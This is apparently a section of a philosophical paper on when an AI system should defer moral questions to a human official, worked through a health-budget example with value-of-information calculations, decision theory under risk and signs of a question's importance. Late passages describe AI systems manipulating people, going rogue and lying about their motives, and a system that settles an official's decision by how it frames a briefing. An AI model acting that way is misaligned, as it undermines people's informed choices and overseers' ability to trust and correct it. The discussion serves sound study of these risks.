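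The tie points to a problem with applying the formula to one decision at a time. Suppose heart care saved 101 people instead of 150. Spraying's lead in life-years would grow to 4,980, and heart care's lead in lives would shrink to one. The formula would still treat these leads as equal, so one life would count for as much as 4,980 life-years. It would therefore hide how much is at stake on each theory, which a filter needs to measure. MacAskill and colleagues themselves think that if little is at stake on some theory, the calculation should reflect that.

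They therefore equalize the variance over all possible options, not just the ones being considered. But there are infinitely many possible options, and the variance depends on how much weight each part of that range receives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it isn't obvious that there is any principled way to choose the weights. Depending on the weights, the rate for the health budget might be far from 80.

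Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, raises a different objection, that no statistical formula can account for how a person's mind changed. If someone comes to value animals and humans equally, it seems to matter whether she now values animals more or humans less. A formula based only on the spread of values must treat both cases alike. In the health budget, it would give the same rate to someone who raised the value of the older patients' lives and to someone who lowered the value of the infants'. Harris concludes that people can only sometimes compare the strength of reasons across moral theories, and suggests that there may be fundamental problems in defining the value of information about value.

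The rate could also come from the person who will decide. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, argues that the trouble comes from asking how much value a theory assigns to an option, and that the agent should instead ask, "how much do I desire this option, supposing this theory is true?" The strengths of one person's desires are already on a single scale. The official might find that she wants the extra 50 lives, supposing lives count equally, as much as she wants 2,000 extra life-years, supposing years are what count. That gives a rate of 40 life-years per life.

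This proposal suits a system that defers because the decision belongs to the official, since she would set the rate herself. However, she would have to think hard about both suppositions before the system could determine whether the question was worth her time. The proposal works much less well for a system that defers to improve accuracy. Makins allows that a rational person may care about morality only to some degree, so an official who is indifferent to insects could give their deaths little weight even when supposing that those deaths are terrible. The system would then drop the question because of what she cares about, which is not evidence about whether insects matter.

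### A tiny credence and ten million life-years

Insects raise the hardest problem for this kind of calculation. Suppose the rate is still 40 and the credences in life-years and equal lives are still even. The system also gives credence 0.001 to a view on which spraying does insects harm worth 10 million years of human life. With a billion mosquitoes, that is less than four days of human life for each. The system can combine this view with either way of counting human benefits.

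Before the system considered insects, spraying led by 1,000 life-years. The insect view subtracts 10,000 from spraying's expected value, so heart care now leads by 9,000. If the system could settle the insect question, it would have a 99.9 percent chance of learning that the harm is not real. It would then switch back to spraying and gain 1,000 life-years, so the expected value of settling the question is about 999 life-years.

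Asking the official whether lives or years count is no longer useful on its own, because the answer would not change the choice. Even if the official said years, spraying's lead of 4,000 would be smaller than the expected harm to insects. The system therefore chooses a programme and drops a question from its list because of a view it considers almost certainly false.

Asking the official may not help either. Suppose she is right about such matters 90 percent of the time, and she says that insects do not count. The system's credence in the insect view should fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. With 10 million life-years at stake, the expected loss is still about 1,100 life-years, which is more than spraying's lead. The system would choose heart care whatever she said, so asking her is worth nothing, even though a perfect answer would be worth 999 life-years.

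Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if a large enough outcome can outweigh any certain benefit, however unlikely that outcome is. Fanaticism becomes a worse problem when a theory forbids something absolutely. MacAskill and colleagues note that if an option is infinitely wrong on one theory and infinitely right on another, someone with any credence in both theories cannot calculate the option's expected value.

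The simplest remedy is to ignore views with very low credence, but any cutoff seems arbitrary. The result also depends on how finely the system divides the views. If it splits the insect view into ten versions with credence 0.0001 each, a cutoff of 0.0005 removes all ten, although it would have kept the undivided view. Small probabilities also add up. If the system ignored a thousand independent views with credence 0.001 each, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one was correct.

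Another remedy is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. In the health budget, the system would choose spraying if it limited the harm to insects to less than a million life-years, and heart care if it set the limit any higher, so whoever chose the limit would also be choosing the programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more general problems. First, it is hard to see why saving one person should count for less because somebody has already saved others. Second, people near the upper limit would have to be extremely averse to risk, preferring a chance of saving some fixed number of people to a chance only 1 percent smaller of saving any number, however large.

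The system could also limit the insect view's influence by setting the gap between the programmes on that view at 4,000 life-years, the same as on the life-years view. The insect question would then be worth only about 4 life-years. But this assumes that the views are incomparable, and someone who believes that the deaths of a billion mosquitoes are a catastrophe will reasonably object that the catastrophe looks small only because of how the system chose to measure it.

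There is also an argument for accepting fanaticism. Suppose an agent can either give a benefit to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all million a slightly larger benefit. The gamble gives each person a better prospect, so refusing it seems wrong, even though it will almost certainly help nobody. But fanatical agents will sometimes give something up to avoid information, which is a drawback in a system that has to decide what to ask.

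MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven could also dominate every choice. They add that a solution for facts will probably work for moral theories too. This is a fair defence of their theory, but they also think nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution, so a developer has to build the filter without one.

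### How rough the numbers can be

The fourth premise of the objection to deferral is that a system can't judge the stakes without settling which answers are live, how likely each one is, and how much each would change the value of the outcomes. The objection is much stronger here than it was against the sensitivity test, because calculating the value of information requires all three and the test required only the first.

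Credences in ethical theories are moral judgements even when they come from a systematic procedure. *Accounting for Context* (2026), for example, considers how AI agents might adjust credences derived from simulated scenarios to fit their situation. Consequentialist theories do badly when an agent has limited resources, so the agent might give utilitarianism less credence when an action's wider consequences are hard to foresee. That may be good practical advice, but many utilitarians would answer that a theory can be true even if it is hard to apply. An agent that lowers its credence for this reason has taken a side against them.

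But a credence often provides very little of the answer. If a system is evenly divided between lives and years, that shows only that both views deserve to be taken seriously, which the test of openness had already established. It doesn't show which view is correct, so the official's judgement could add a great deal.

The system also may not need exact figures. MacAskill and colleagues admit that the value of imperfect moral information is very hard to calculate, but think that in most cases it is enough to see that it is quite large. A filter that only has to rank the questions can work with even less precision. Suppose the system's credence in equal lives could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the exchange rate anything from 20 to 70. The answer is worth between 300 and about 1,870 life-years when the system considers the question alone. Even the low end of that range places the question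 above any whose answer could be worth at most 200.

Even for insects, the system can be very vague about its credence. If the harm would be 10 million life-years, the answer is worth between 900 and 1,000 life-years whether the credence is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. But the system cannot be as vague about the size of the harm. At a credence of 1 in 1,000, the answer is worth only 9 life-years if each mosquito's death counts for about five minutes of human life, and 999 if it counts for nine hours or more. To rank the question, the system has to decide whether five minutes or nine hours is closer to the truth, and that is a large part of what it would ask the official.

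## When the value of asking depends on the answer

Calculating the value of information normally assumes a rule for handling risk. The ice-cream seller averaged his possible profits, and the health budget calculation averaged life-years. But some philosophers deny that rational people have to choose by averages. A system deciding whether to ask which rule is right already needs a rule to calculate what the answer is worth.

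*The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) gives an example in which two theories of rational choice imply different answers about what someone should do, but both imply that she should not find out which theory is correct, even if she could do so without giving anything up.

### Two ways to weigh a risk

Rita owns a sticker and can trade it for a gamble on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, she wins a coffee mug, and if it lands tails, she gets nothing. Her *utilities*, which measure how much she values each result, are 96 for the mug, 32 for the sticker and 0 for neither.

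Under *expected utility theory*, she should multiply each utility by its probability and add up the results. The gamble is worth half of 96, or 48, so she should gamble. The theory allows caution about money, because a second thousand dollars may bring a person less utility than the first, but it allows no further caution about utility itself.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people may be cautious in this further way. Her *risk-weighted expected utility theory* starts from the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well:

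Value = u₀ + r(p₁) · (u₁ − u₀) + r(p₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + …

Here u₀ is the utility of the worst result, u₁ that of the next worst, and p₁ the chance of getting at least u₁. The function r turns chances into weights. If it leaves every chance unchanged, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Russell uses a function that squares each chance, so a chance of one half has a weight of one quarter. The gamble is then worth a quarter of 96, or 24, and Rita should keep her sticker.

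### Why both theories refuse the oracle

Rita knows that one of the two theories is correct and thinks they are equally likely. Before she decides, an oracle offers to tell her for free which one it is. She has no interest in decision theory for its own sake, so the offer is useful only if it improves her choice.

If the oracle names expected utility theory, she will gamble, and if it names the risk-weighted theory, she will keep the sticker. Consulting it gives her four equally likely results, with utilities of 96, 0, 32 and 32, which average 40. On the risk-weighted theory, her three-quarters chance of at least 32 contributes 9/16 of 32, or 18. Her one-quarter chance of 96 adds 1/16 of the further 64, or 4, so consulting the oracle is worth 22.

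| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted | Average of the two | Each theory counted only where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Consult the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

The oracle ranks below gambling under both theories, and it ranks last of the three options when the two theories' values are averaged. The last column shows Russell's repair.

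Consulting the oracle scores low because it amounts to choosing at random between gambling and keeping the sticker. How the coin lands doesn't depend on which theory is correct, and on either theory, a random choice between two options is no better than choosing the better one. By the standards of expected utility theory, consulting the oracle gives Rita a 50 percent chance of making a mistake that she could avoid by gambling.

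This is awkward for a significance filter because two of its tools now give conflicting results. The question matters under sensitivity analysis, since the theories recommend different choices about the gamble. But if the filter checks whether each theory recommends consulting the oracle, both recommend against it.

Russell shows that the problem affects not only averaging but any rule that prefers one option to another whenever every rival theory does. These rules include acting on the most probable theory and several proposals to let the theories vote. If Rita should consult the oracle, then both of her theories are wrong about whether she should, and the correct rule is a third competitor that cannot be neutral between them.

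### Good's theorem

The result seems to contradict a well-known theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in the 1960s. According to the theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximizes it. She either makes the choice she would have made anyway or switches to one she expects to be better.

London and Mohseni (2025) point out in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that the theorem can fail if a person's choice affects how likely each possible state of the world is, or if other people react to her becoming better informed. The theorem also requires her to be consistent over time.

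The theorem doesn't apply to Rita, for a different reason. It covers people who are certain to go on maximizing expected utility, and the oracle may tell her that she shouldn't. Even if expected utility theory is correct, she isn't certain of it before she asks, so by its standards she risks receiving an answer that would lead her to choose badly.

### Counting each theory only where it is correct

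Russell's repair depends on separating whether a theory recommends an option from how good the option is if that theory is correct. Suppose someone offers Rita a bet that pays 10 if the risk-weighted theory is correct and loses her 2 if expected utility theory is correct. If she thinks the two theories are equally likely, the bet is worth 4 on average, so expected utility theory recommends it. But she is certain to lose 2 if expected utility theory is correct. The theory recommends the bet only because of what she would win if the theory were false.

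Russell's reply to a theory that passes judgement on such cases is "who asked you?" Nobody should follow expected utility theory in a situation where it is false, so its opinion of that situation should not count. The repaired rule, *expected conditional choiceworthiness*, takes each theory's value for an option on the assumption that the theory is correct, multiplies it by the credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

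ECC(A) = Σ P(Vᵢ is correct) · Vᵢ(A, given that Vᵢ is correct)

If expected utility theory is correct, consulting the oracle leads Rita to gamble, which is worth 48 under that theory. If the risk-weighted theory is correct, the oracle leads her to keep the sticker, which is worth 32 under that theory. The average is 40. The other two options are still worth 36 and 32 because the coin doesn't depend on which theory is correct, so consulting the oracle is now the best option by 4.

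Russell also proves that anyone who thinks a free and complete answer is always worth having must use this form, combining the theories' conditional verdicts, though not necessarily by averaging them. For instance, they could give extra weight to whichever theory rates an option lowest. But every theory they consider possible must have some influence, if only to break ties, so they can't just follow their favourite.

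If she also values partial answers, such as learning that one of five theories is false, she has to assign numbers to each theory's ranking of the options and add them up. The numbers need only preserve the order of each ranking, so she doesn't need an agreed exchange rate between the theories before she starts, but choosing the numbers in effect sets one.

The same distinction matters in the health budget, which doesn't involve attitudes to risk. If a life is converted to 40 life-years and the two views get equal credence, learning whether lives or years count was worth 1,000 life-years. That calculation already used Russell's repaired rule, because it valued the plan of asking at spraying's 7,000 life-years only if years are what count, and at heart care's 6,000 only if lives count equally.

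Suppose instead that each moral view scored the whole plan of asking, including the case in which that view is false. Asking gives an even chance of 7,000 or 3,000 on the life-years view, and an even chance of 4,000 or 6,000 on the equal-lives view. Both average 5,000, while spraying without asking averages 5,500, so a free and perfectly reliable answer would appear to make things worse by 500 life-years. A developer could easily make this mistake by building one model for each moral view, having every model score the option of consulting the official, and averaging the scores.

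### Presents from an angel and a devil

Russell credits essentially the same rule to Podgorski, who reached it from a different puzzle in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*. An angel who is honest and knows what is good brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She can tell from the sound inside that the box holds one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She is evenly divided between two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, the values are reversed.

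Heloise should obviously open the present. But she thinks each creature is equally likely, so opening it has an expected value of −0.5 under each theory, and the average of the two is also −0.5. If a devil had brought the present and honestly promised something very bad, the numbers would be the same. A rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two presents the same way.

The calculation leaves out the connection between the theories and the creatures. If Theory A is correct, the angel must have brought an azzip, and if Theory B is correct, the angel must have brought a buzzip. Podgorski therefore calculates each theory's expected value using the probabilities Heloise would have if that theory were correct. With those probabilities, opening the angel's present is worth 1 and opening the devil's is worth −2.

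Podgorski also gives a more ordinary example, in which someone's wise friend spends her Saturdays volunteering for the worthiest cause, so guessing where to find her requires a view about which cause that is. Similarly, a health official who is a good judge of moral questions is more likely to say that years are what count if that is true. A system that estimated what she would say separately from what is true would miss this connection and rate asking her no better than tossing a coin.

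Podgorski uses the example of the presents to argue against philosophers who hold that only uncertainty about facts affects what a person ought to do. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, calls these philosophers "Excluders" and defends them against the argument. They can describe the choice more simply, since Heloise is certain that the angel is honest and promised something good. She doesn't need to think about creatures or theories. This answers the example well, but only because the angel has already told her how good the result will be.

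Robinson then constructs harder cases, including one about AI. Tia has to decide whether doctors may inject her child with a serum that doubles intelligence, and she is unsure which of two moral theories is true. She also believes that a new superintelligent AI knows everything and answers truthfully, so her doubt about the theories amounts to doubt about what the AI would say. If factual doubts count and moral doubts don't, it is hard to know whether hers should count. Robinson thinks Excluders can still avoid this problem, but only by adopting a specific account of when uncertainty is relevant and giving up the usual way of separating moral from factual uncertainty.

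The dispute matters here because using credences in moral theories to filter questions means rejecting the Excluders' view. A system that followed their view would have to work out which kind of doubt it had about mosquitoes. Doubt about whether a mosquito's nervous system can produce pain would count, but doubt about whether that pain matters would not. William MacAskill and Toby Ord object that on this view, someone unsure which kind of doubt she has about eating chicken might have to spend a great deal on finding out, which seems bizarre. Robinson replies that people sometimes do have good reason to investigate their own uncertainty. That seems right, but a system that already has too many questions to answer would then have to investigate its own uncertainty as well.

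### When a free fact does harm

The repaired rule also has an odd consequence. In Russell's second example, Rico is undecided between a risk-neutral theory and a risk-averse one that squares each probability. As before, each theory counts only where it is correct. Rico can keep a sure 23 or take a gamble. If the risk-neutral theory is correct, the gamble also pays 23. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the payoff depends on two fair coins. The gamble pays 32 if the first coin lands tails, 96 if both land heads, and nothing if the first lands heads and the second tails.

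On the risk-neutral theory, the gamble and the sure 23 are equally good. On the risk-averse theory, the gamble is worth only 22, by the same calculation that gave 22 for Rita's oracle. Rico should therefore take the sure 23, because it is better on one theory and no worse on the other.

He could instead look at the first coin before choosing. On the risk-averse theory, the gamble would then be worth 24 if the coin had landed heads and 32 if it had landed tails. Both are more than 23, and the options are still equal on the risk-neutral theory, so he would gamble whatever he saw. Looking therefore commits him to a gamble he now thinks is worse than the sure 23, so he should refuse to look, even though the information is free, true and relevant.

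The trouble comes from the risk-averse theory. According to Harris, who combines results by Blackwell, Good and Wakker, only people who maximize expected utility always accept free information about facts. Because the repaired rule gives some influence to every theory that might be right, people who follow it sometimes refuse such information too. So as long as risk aversion might be rational, nobody can consistently want every free answer about what is rational and every free fact.

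Russell considers three ways to resolve the conflict. People could stop insisting that normative answers are always worth having, accept that facts sometimes aren't, or take the conflict as a sign that neither kind of information always has value. Russell finds the conflict puzzling and does not choose among them. The second option is probably the hardest to build into a filter, which would then have to include a check on whether looking up a mortality rate could do harm before anyone looked it up.

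MacAskill and colleagues argued that moral information becomes more valuable as the stakes rise. Harris points out that if the information has negative value, higher stakes make it worse. Harris also proves that free information is safe on every reasonable theory of risk only if no possible message would make the best option look worse than the best option looks now. Little information could pass this test. Even a weather forecast for the ice-cream seller fails, because a forecast of rain would leave him expecting no profit instead of $15.

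### Doubts about the repaired rule

Someone could also doubt the repaired rule, which suggests that she needs another rule for handling that doubt, and so on without end. Russell answers that she needs no further rule, because a doubt about how to combine theories is itself a doubt about what she should do. What she should do depends on the correct way of combining the theories, whether or not she knows what it is.

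This stops the regress, but it means admitting that people often cannot know what they ought to do. Russell accepts this, and adds that the version of the rule that adds up numbers also recommends learning which way of combining theories is correct, if somebody offers to say. The answer is correct but not very helpful to a developer, because the filter has to use some rule, and if it uses the wrong one, it will select the wrong questions to ask without any sign of a mistake.

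### What a filter has to assume

A health ministry could face a choice similar to Rita's. Suppose a new vaccine has an even chance of saving 96 people or nobody, an existing treatment is certain to save 32, and each life saved adds the same utility. The philosophical question is whether the ministry may be cautious about lives. A filter that averaged the two theories' overall verdicts would not send this question to an infallible adviser, but one that used Russell's rule would. Whoever built the filter would therefore take a side by choosing its rule.

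However, the developer only has to take a side on the fairly narrow question of how to combine theories of risk, not on whether caution about lives is rational. This gives some support to the objection that judging the stakes already partly answers the question, but the partial answer is about procedure and doesn't answer most of what the ministry wants to know.

The example also assumes that the oracle is never wrong. Suppose it is right only 80 percent of the time, whichever theory is correct. Rita should still act on its report if she hears it, because a report in favour of the risk-weighted theory would lower the value of gambling to 28.8, below 32. But under the repaired rule, asking and then following the report is worth about 35.7, while gambling without asking is worth 36, so she should refuse to hear the report even though it is free and she would follow it. If the oracle is right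 90 percent of the time, asking is worth about 37.7, and she should ask.

Officials and philosophers are fallible, so the repair doesn't guarantee that consulting them about risk is worthwhile. Rico's problem returns because a report from a fallible source is partly an ordinary fact about what somebody said, and a rule that gives weight to risk-averse theories doesn't always recommend learning such facts. The assumption of infallibility is more realistic if the system defers because the decision is the official's to make. Her answer then settles how much risk the ministry will take, so it can't be mistaken in the way that a view about the correct decision theory can.

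The difficulty also depends on what the question is about. Russell notes that the two kinds of information need not conflict when the theories disagree only about how good the outcomes are. All four questions in the health budget are of this kind. If the system is confident that it should maximize expected value, and has settled the exchange rates, a free answer to any of them cannot lower the expected result, even from an official who is often wrong, because at worst the system would ignore her. Most everyday decisions are probably closer to the health budget than to Rita's gamble, though a ministry that plans for pandemics or floods will face questions about caution fairly often.

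London and Mohseni prove a more hopeful result for a person who is still working out what she values. Under fairly broad conditions, pausing to refine her values has positive expected utility. In their example of such refinement, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until each thinks more carefully about how it could be divided. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want. Similarly, an official who had never thought about insects might realize that some ways of spraying kill far fewer of them than others.

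One condition of the proof is that a person's present valuation of an option equals the average of what she expects to think of it after reflection. An official who knows that the system's briefings tend to leave people keener on heart care does not meet this condition, so the proof gives her no assurance that reading another briefing will help.

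## Using signs of importance in place of an answer

To calculate what an answer is worth, a system needs credences, a way to compare stakes across moral theories and a rule for handling risk, and philosophers dispute all three. A developer could instead have the system look for features that usually go with high stakes. Banks do something similar when they hold a payment because it is large and goes to a new account, before anyone knows whether it is fraudulent.

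Five features seem suitable as signs that a philosophical question is important: the decision is irreversible, it affects many people, the same assumption recurs in many other decisions, the problem is new, or informed people disagree about it. At first sight, someone with no view about infants or insects could check for all five.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

Economists have worked out the case for irreversibility in the most detail. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) describes authorities who must choose between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to loggers. Preserving the forest leaves them the option of logging it later, while logging it cannot be undone. A simple cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average, and so ignores anything the authorities might learn in the meantime.

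Suppose that from next year the land will be worth 60 if it has been logged. If the forest is still standing, it is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and the authorities will know which by then. If they had to decide now, logging would be better, because the forest is worth only 50 on average. If they wait, they can keep the forest if it is worth 100 and log it if it is worth nothing, which averages 80. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 20, and they should log now only if starting a year early brings in more than that.

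Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for two periods. In this example, his formula becomes:

Option value = E[max(L, F)] − max(E[L], E[F])

Here L is the future value of the logged land, F is the future value of the standing forest, and E is the expected value given today's information. The result is never negative, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher points out that it is a value of information, conditional on the decision-maker not yet having given up the choice.

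A filter can use irreversibility as a sign of importance without answering the underlying question. A system that maximizes expected value can work out that an irreversible step calls for some extra caution before determining whether forests matter at all. But it can't work out how much caution without estimating what the forest is worth, which is the kind of question it was meant to defer. If the forest were worth 70 in the good case instead of 100, the option value would fall from 20 to 5.

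Waiting is also useless if nobody learns anything, as both Fisher and the OECD point out. Biologists may well discover more about mosquitoes' nervous systems over the next ten years, but philosophers are much less likely to agree on how bad a mosquito's death is. If the authorities had only a 10 percent chance of learning the forest's value by next year, their option would be worth 2. A system that asks an official does not have to wait for philosophers, but asking helps only if her answer is informative.

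United States law already uses irreversibility to determine when officials must pause and examine a decision. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes a statute that requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed project. Courts require agencies to do this early enough to change their plans. The statute works much like a significance filter because it requires this discussion without specifying what a forest is worth.

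Sunstein also shows why irreversibility is a harder sign to check than it looks. Every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. A couple who spend July in Greece, for example, can never spend that July anywhere else. People who worry about irreversible harm must therefore mean a lasting change that is both bad and serious, unlike the loss of a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but hardly matters. Calling a change bad and serious is a value judgement. Sunstein adds that some people who call the loss of a species irreversible are making an ethical claim rather than describing a lost option, because they mean that the species was unique and that no sum of money is equivalent to it.

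Every option may also carry irreversible losses. Cutting fossil fuel use may lead a country to build more nuclear plants, which also carry lasting risks. In the health budget, infants die if the ministry funds heart care, sixty-year-olds die if it funds spraying, and both groups die if it waits. The sign applies to every option, so the system cannot use it to choose which of the four questions to send.

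Reversibility works better as a sign of importance when the choice is between methods of mosquito control. Suppose the ministry could either spray for one season or release engineered mosquitoes that wipe out the species. The system can determine, without taking a view about insects, that only the second plan would prevent a later official from reversing the decision.

### Counting those affected and counting decisions

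The number of people affected seems even easier to check, and on most moral theories, it is worse to wrong a million people than to wrong one. The system should count only people whose treatment depends on the answer to the philosophical question. A ministry's new letterhead reaches millions of people, but no philosophical question about it makes much difference to them.

Counting how many individuals a question affects requires first deciding which individuals matter. The health budget affects 250 patients, and if only people matter, the question about insects concerns nobody. If mosquitoes matter too, that question concerns a billion individuals and easily comes first.

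Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, describes three views that each imply the equivalent of about a million human victims a year in the United States, but disagree about who the victims are. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the country tolerates the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If consciousness is what matters, and a pig has a hundredth as much of it as a person, then killing a hundred million pigs a year is as bad as killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor animals count, about a million women a year still become pregnant by accident and raise the child, presumably because their culture taught them that this was right, and doing so often greatly disrupts their plans.

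The system could avoid choosing by counting every creature that counts under at least one live answer. This would include the mosquitoes. It might also make hand-washing the most serious issue in public health, because soap kills enormous numbers of bacteria and Williams mentions the possibility that being alive is what matters. To exclude bacteria, the system has to say that this answer is not live, which is a much smaller commitment than a view about mosquitoes but still a commitment about who counts.

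Repetition presupposes less, since a developer can check it by counting the decisions that rest on the same assumption. With one life set at 40 life-years and even credences, a perfect answer about whether lives or years count was worth 1,000 life-years. If 50 districts face the same budget and the system applies the same assumption to each, one answer is worth 50,000 life-years. The system's errors accumulate, whereas those of 50 officials with different views who chose separately might cancel out. This makes repetition especially relevant to AI systems, since a developer may run many copies of one model.

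Someone must still judge whether two decisions contain the same question. Spraying to prevent malaria and spraying to keep a hotel garden pleasant both kill mosquitoes, but a person could approve of one and not the other without any view on exactly how much insects matter. A system that groups the two decisions together needs a way to identify which differences between them are morally relevant.

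### Unfamiliar and disputed problems

The case for paying attention to new problems comes from moral psychology. Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Gut reactions are fast but inflexible, while conscious reasoning is slow but can handle almost any problem. Gut reactions work well only when trial and error has shaped them. That trial and error can come from our biological ancestors, who left us with a fear of snakes, from our culture, which can teach us to fear guns that have never harmed us, or from our own experience, as when a child touches a hot stove.

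Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if people have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" of it. He thinks reliably good instincts about such a problem would be a "cognitive miracle", so people should rely on conscious reasoning instead. He suspects that climate change, global terrorism and much of bioethics are unfamiliar. He also uses brain imaging to argue that, on such problems, people should trust judgements about consequences more than judgements about rules and duties. A filter doesn't need that conclusion and should avoid it, because adopting it would mean taking a side between moral theories.

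To check for novelty, a system could look for earlier cases that people have dealt with and discussed. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, doubts that anyone can sort problems by novelty. Greene treats learning to drive as an unfamiliar problem, but learners can already judge distances, and most have spent years as passengers. Guns are a recent invention, yet Greene thinks culture has given people suitable reactions to them. Even a problem as old as disease comes with new circumstances every time. Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the concept of an unfamiliar problem.

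That conclusion seems too strong, since a filter only has to judge that one problem is less familiar than another. The idea of trial and error has a more serious weakness. People who misjudge how much an insect matters get no feedback comparable to the burn from touching a hot stove. They have been killing mosquitoes for thousands of years without that kind of correction. A system that looks for new problems will therefore treat spraying as familiar and miss the question of how much the insects matter.

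When people can't tell whether a problem is unfamiliar, Greene suggests using disagreement about what to do, not about why to do it, as a substitute. If two people know the same facts and still disagree, they probably have conflicting gut reactions, and at least one of those reactions is wrong. The system can look for such disagreement in the same places it looked for evidence that a question was open, such as expert surveys.

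Disagreement among informed people is a good reason to distrust quick judgement, but it doesn't show how much is at stake, because people also argue about trivial things. Using it as a sign of importance also requires deciding who counts as informed. A ministry that consulted only pest-control experts about mosquitoes would probably find that they all agreed.

### When a mistake becomes permanent

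In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith uses permanence to separate the philosophical questions that AI systems must get right from those that can wait. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes here for himself. He is interested in philosophy as a way of extending concepts from familiar cases to strange ones. AI researchers face a similar problem in *out-of-distribution generalization*, which is how a system behaves on inputs unlike its training data. As AI changes the world, AI systems will have to apply human concepts such as honesty to situations no human has faced.

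One of Carlsmith's examples is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this case. People may still want AI systems to extend it by a method those people would endorse on reflection, even though they cannot say what that method is. He calls this "human-like philosophy". He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do it, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

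He also warns against exaggerating the problem. Developers need systems that follow instructions and do not go rogue. They do not have to settle every question that a good future depends on, or even know how they would settle it. It doesn't take subtle philosophy to recognize that the worst things a rogue system could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are undesirable. When a system that isn't rogue is unsure about a philosophical issue, it may often be able to "just ask us".

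Most philosophical mistakes, in his view, are also recoverable. People probably make them constantly, on questions as varied as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, whether a remark was dishonest, and whether a fetus is a person. These mistakes can be very harmful, but they become existential only if they lead people permanently down the wrong path.

Carlsmith adds that borderline cases often matter less. Someone who values life might wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a simple computer simulation is alive. There may be no answer, in which case there is less reason to care. If it counts as alive, whatever made it a borderline case probably also means it has less of what makes life valuable.

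This is persuasive about the simulation, but it doesn't settle the case of mosquitoes. A mosquito might be a borderline case because it has only a trace of whatever makes a life matter. Each death would then matter little, though a billion could still add up. Or it might be a borderline case only because nobody knows whether it feels pain. If it does, the pain could be intense, so the doubt doesn't lower the stakes. A system that dropped the question because mosquitoes are a borderline case would first have to determine which kind they are, and that is part of what is in dispute. Carlsmith says only that borderline cases *often* matter less, which allows for exceptions like this.

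His test also depends on who has to recover. Humanity will recover from a badly spent health budget even though patients die because of it. No answer to any of the four questions is likely to set the world permanently on the wrong path, so a system that raised only existential questions would not send the official any of them. Such a high bar is reasonable for Carlsmith's subject, superintelligent AI, but a health ministry needs a lower one. But if the bar is harm that is permanent for the people who suffer it, every option in the ministry's budget meets it.

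### When the question settles the answer

Carlsmith's main example of an existential question is what counts as manipulation. He thinks that people would, on reflection, care a great deal about this, and that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems came to manipulate them systematically. People being manipulated are presumably also less able to notice and correct the mistake. Yet philosophers understand manipulation poorly. Brainwashing is an obvious case, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulation.

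Highly capable systems will also face such cases all the time. They will be able to predict and control people's responses far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers, so ordinary experience gives little guidance. Carlsmith would postpone some other sensitive questions, such as policy on settling space, until better AI systems can help with them. Questions about manipulation cannot wait, because the advanced systems helping with the postponed questions will already be able to manipulate their users.

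A system that is unsure whether some way of dealing with people is manipulative may be unable to ask them. The situation may be too complicated for a person to understand. Carlsmith imagines, for example, a superintelligence that deals with a million bots through some very complex data structure. There may also be no time to get an answer. Finally, explaining the situation can itself raise the question of manipulation, because the system may know that the person's answer will depend on how it presents the matter.

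This last problem isn't limited to questions about manipulation. Suppose the system predicts that the health official will choose spraying if her briefing opens with 7,000 years of life against 3,000, and heart care if it opens with 150 people against 100. Both comparisons are true, but one has to come first, so the system will decide the budget by choosing the order. Wei Dai worried that queries might corrupt an overseer's values over time, but here a single honest query is enough to determine the official's decision.

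The system could tell the official that her answer seems to depend on the order. That would probably help, since she could then think about why. But the warning also affects how the question is presented, and a good enough system could predict its effect too. It may be better to have someone else write the question, such as ministry staff who don't know what the system predicts.

If the system consults her for accuracy, it gains little by asking, because an answer that changes with the wording is poor evidence about whether years or lives count. If it consults her because the decision is hers, then by choosing the wording it has in effect made the decision itself and attributed it to her. In both cases, the system can check for the problem by comparing the answers it predicts for different wordings, which doesn't require a view of its own about lives and years.

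Carlsmith gives further examples of questions that might be existential, including what counts as honesty for an AI system. AI systems may make policy in areas that people can't easily follow, and wrong answers about how to govern the world or settle space could become locked in. A system with a mistaken theory of rational choice might do catastrophic damage in a conflict or negotiation. All these cases involve both novelty and permanence.

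### Wrongs that few people disputed

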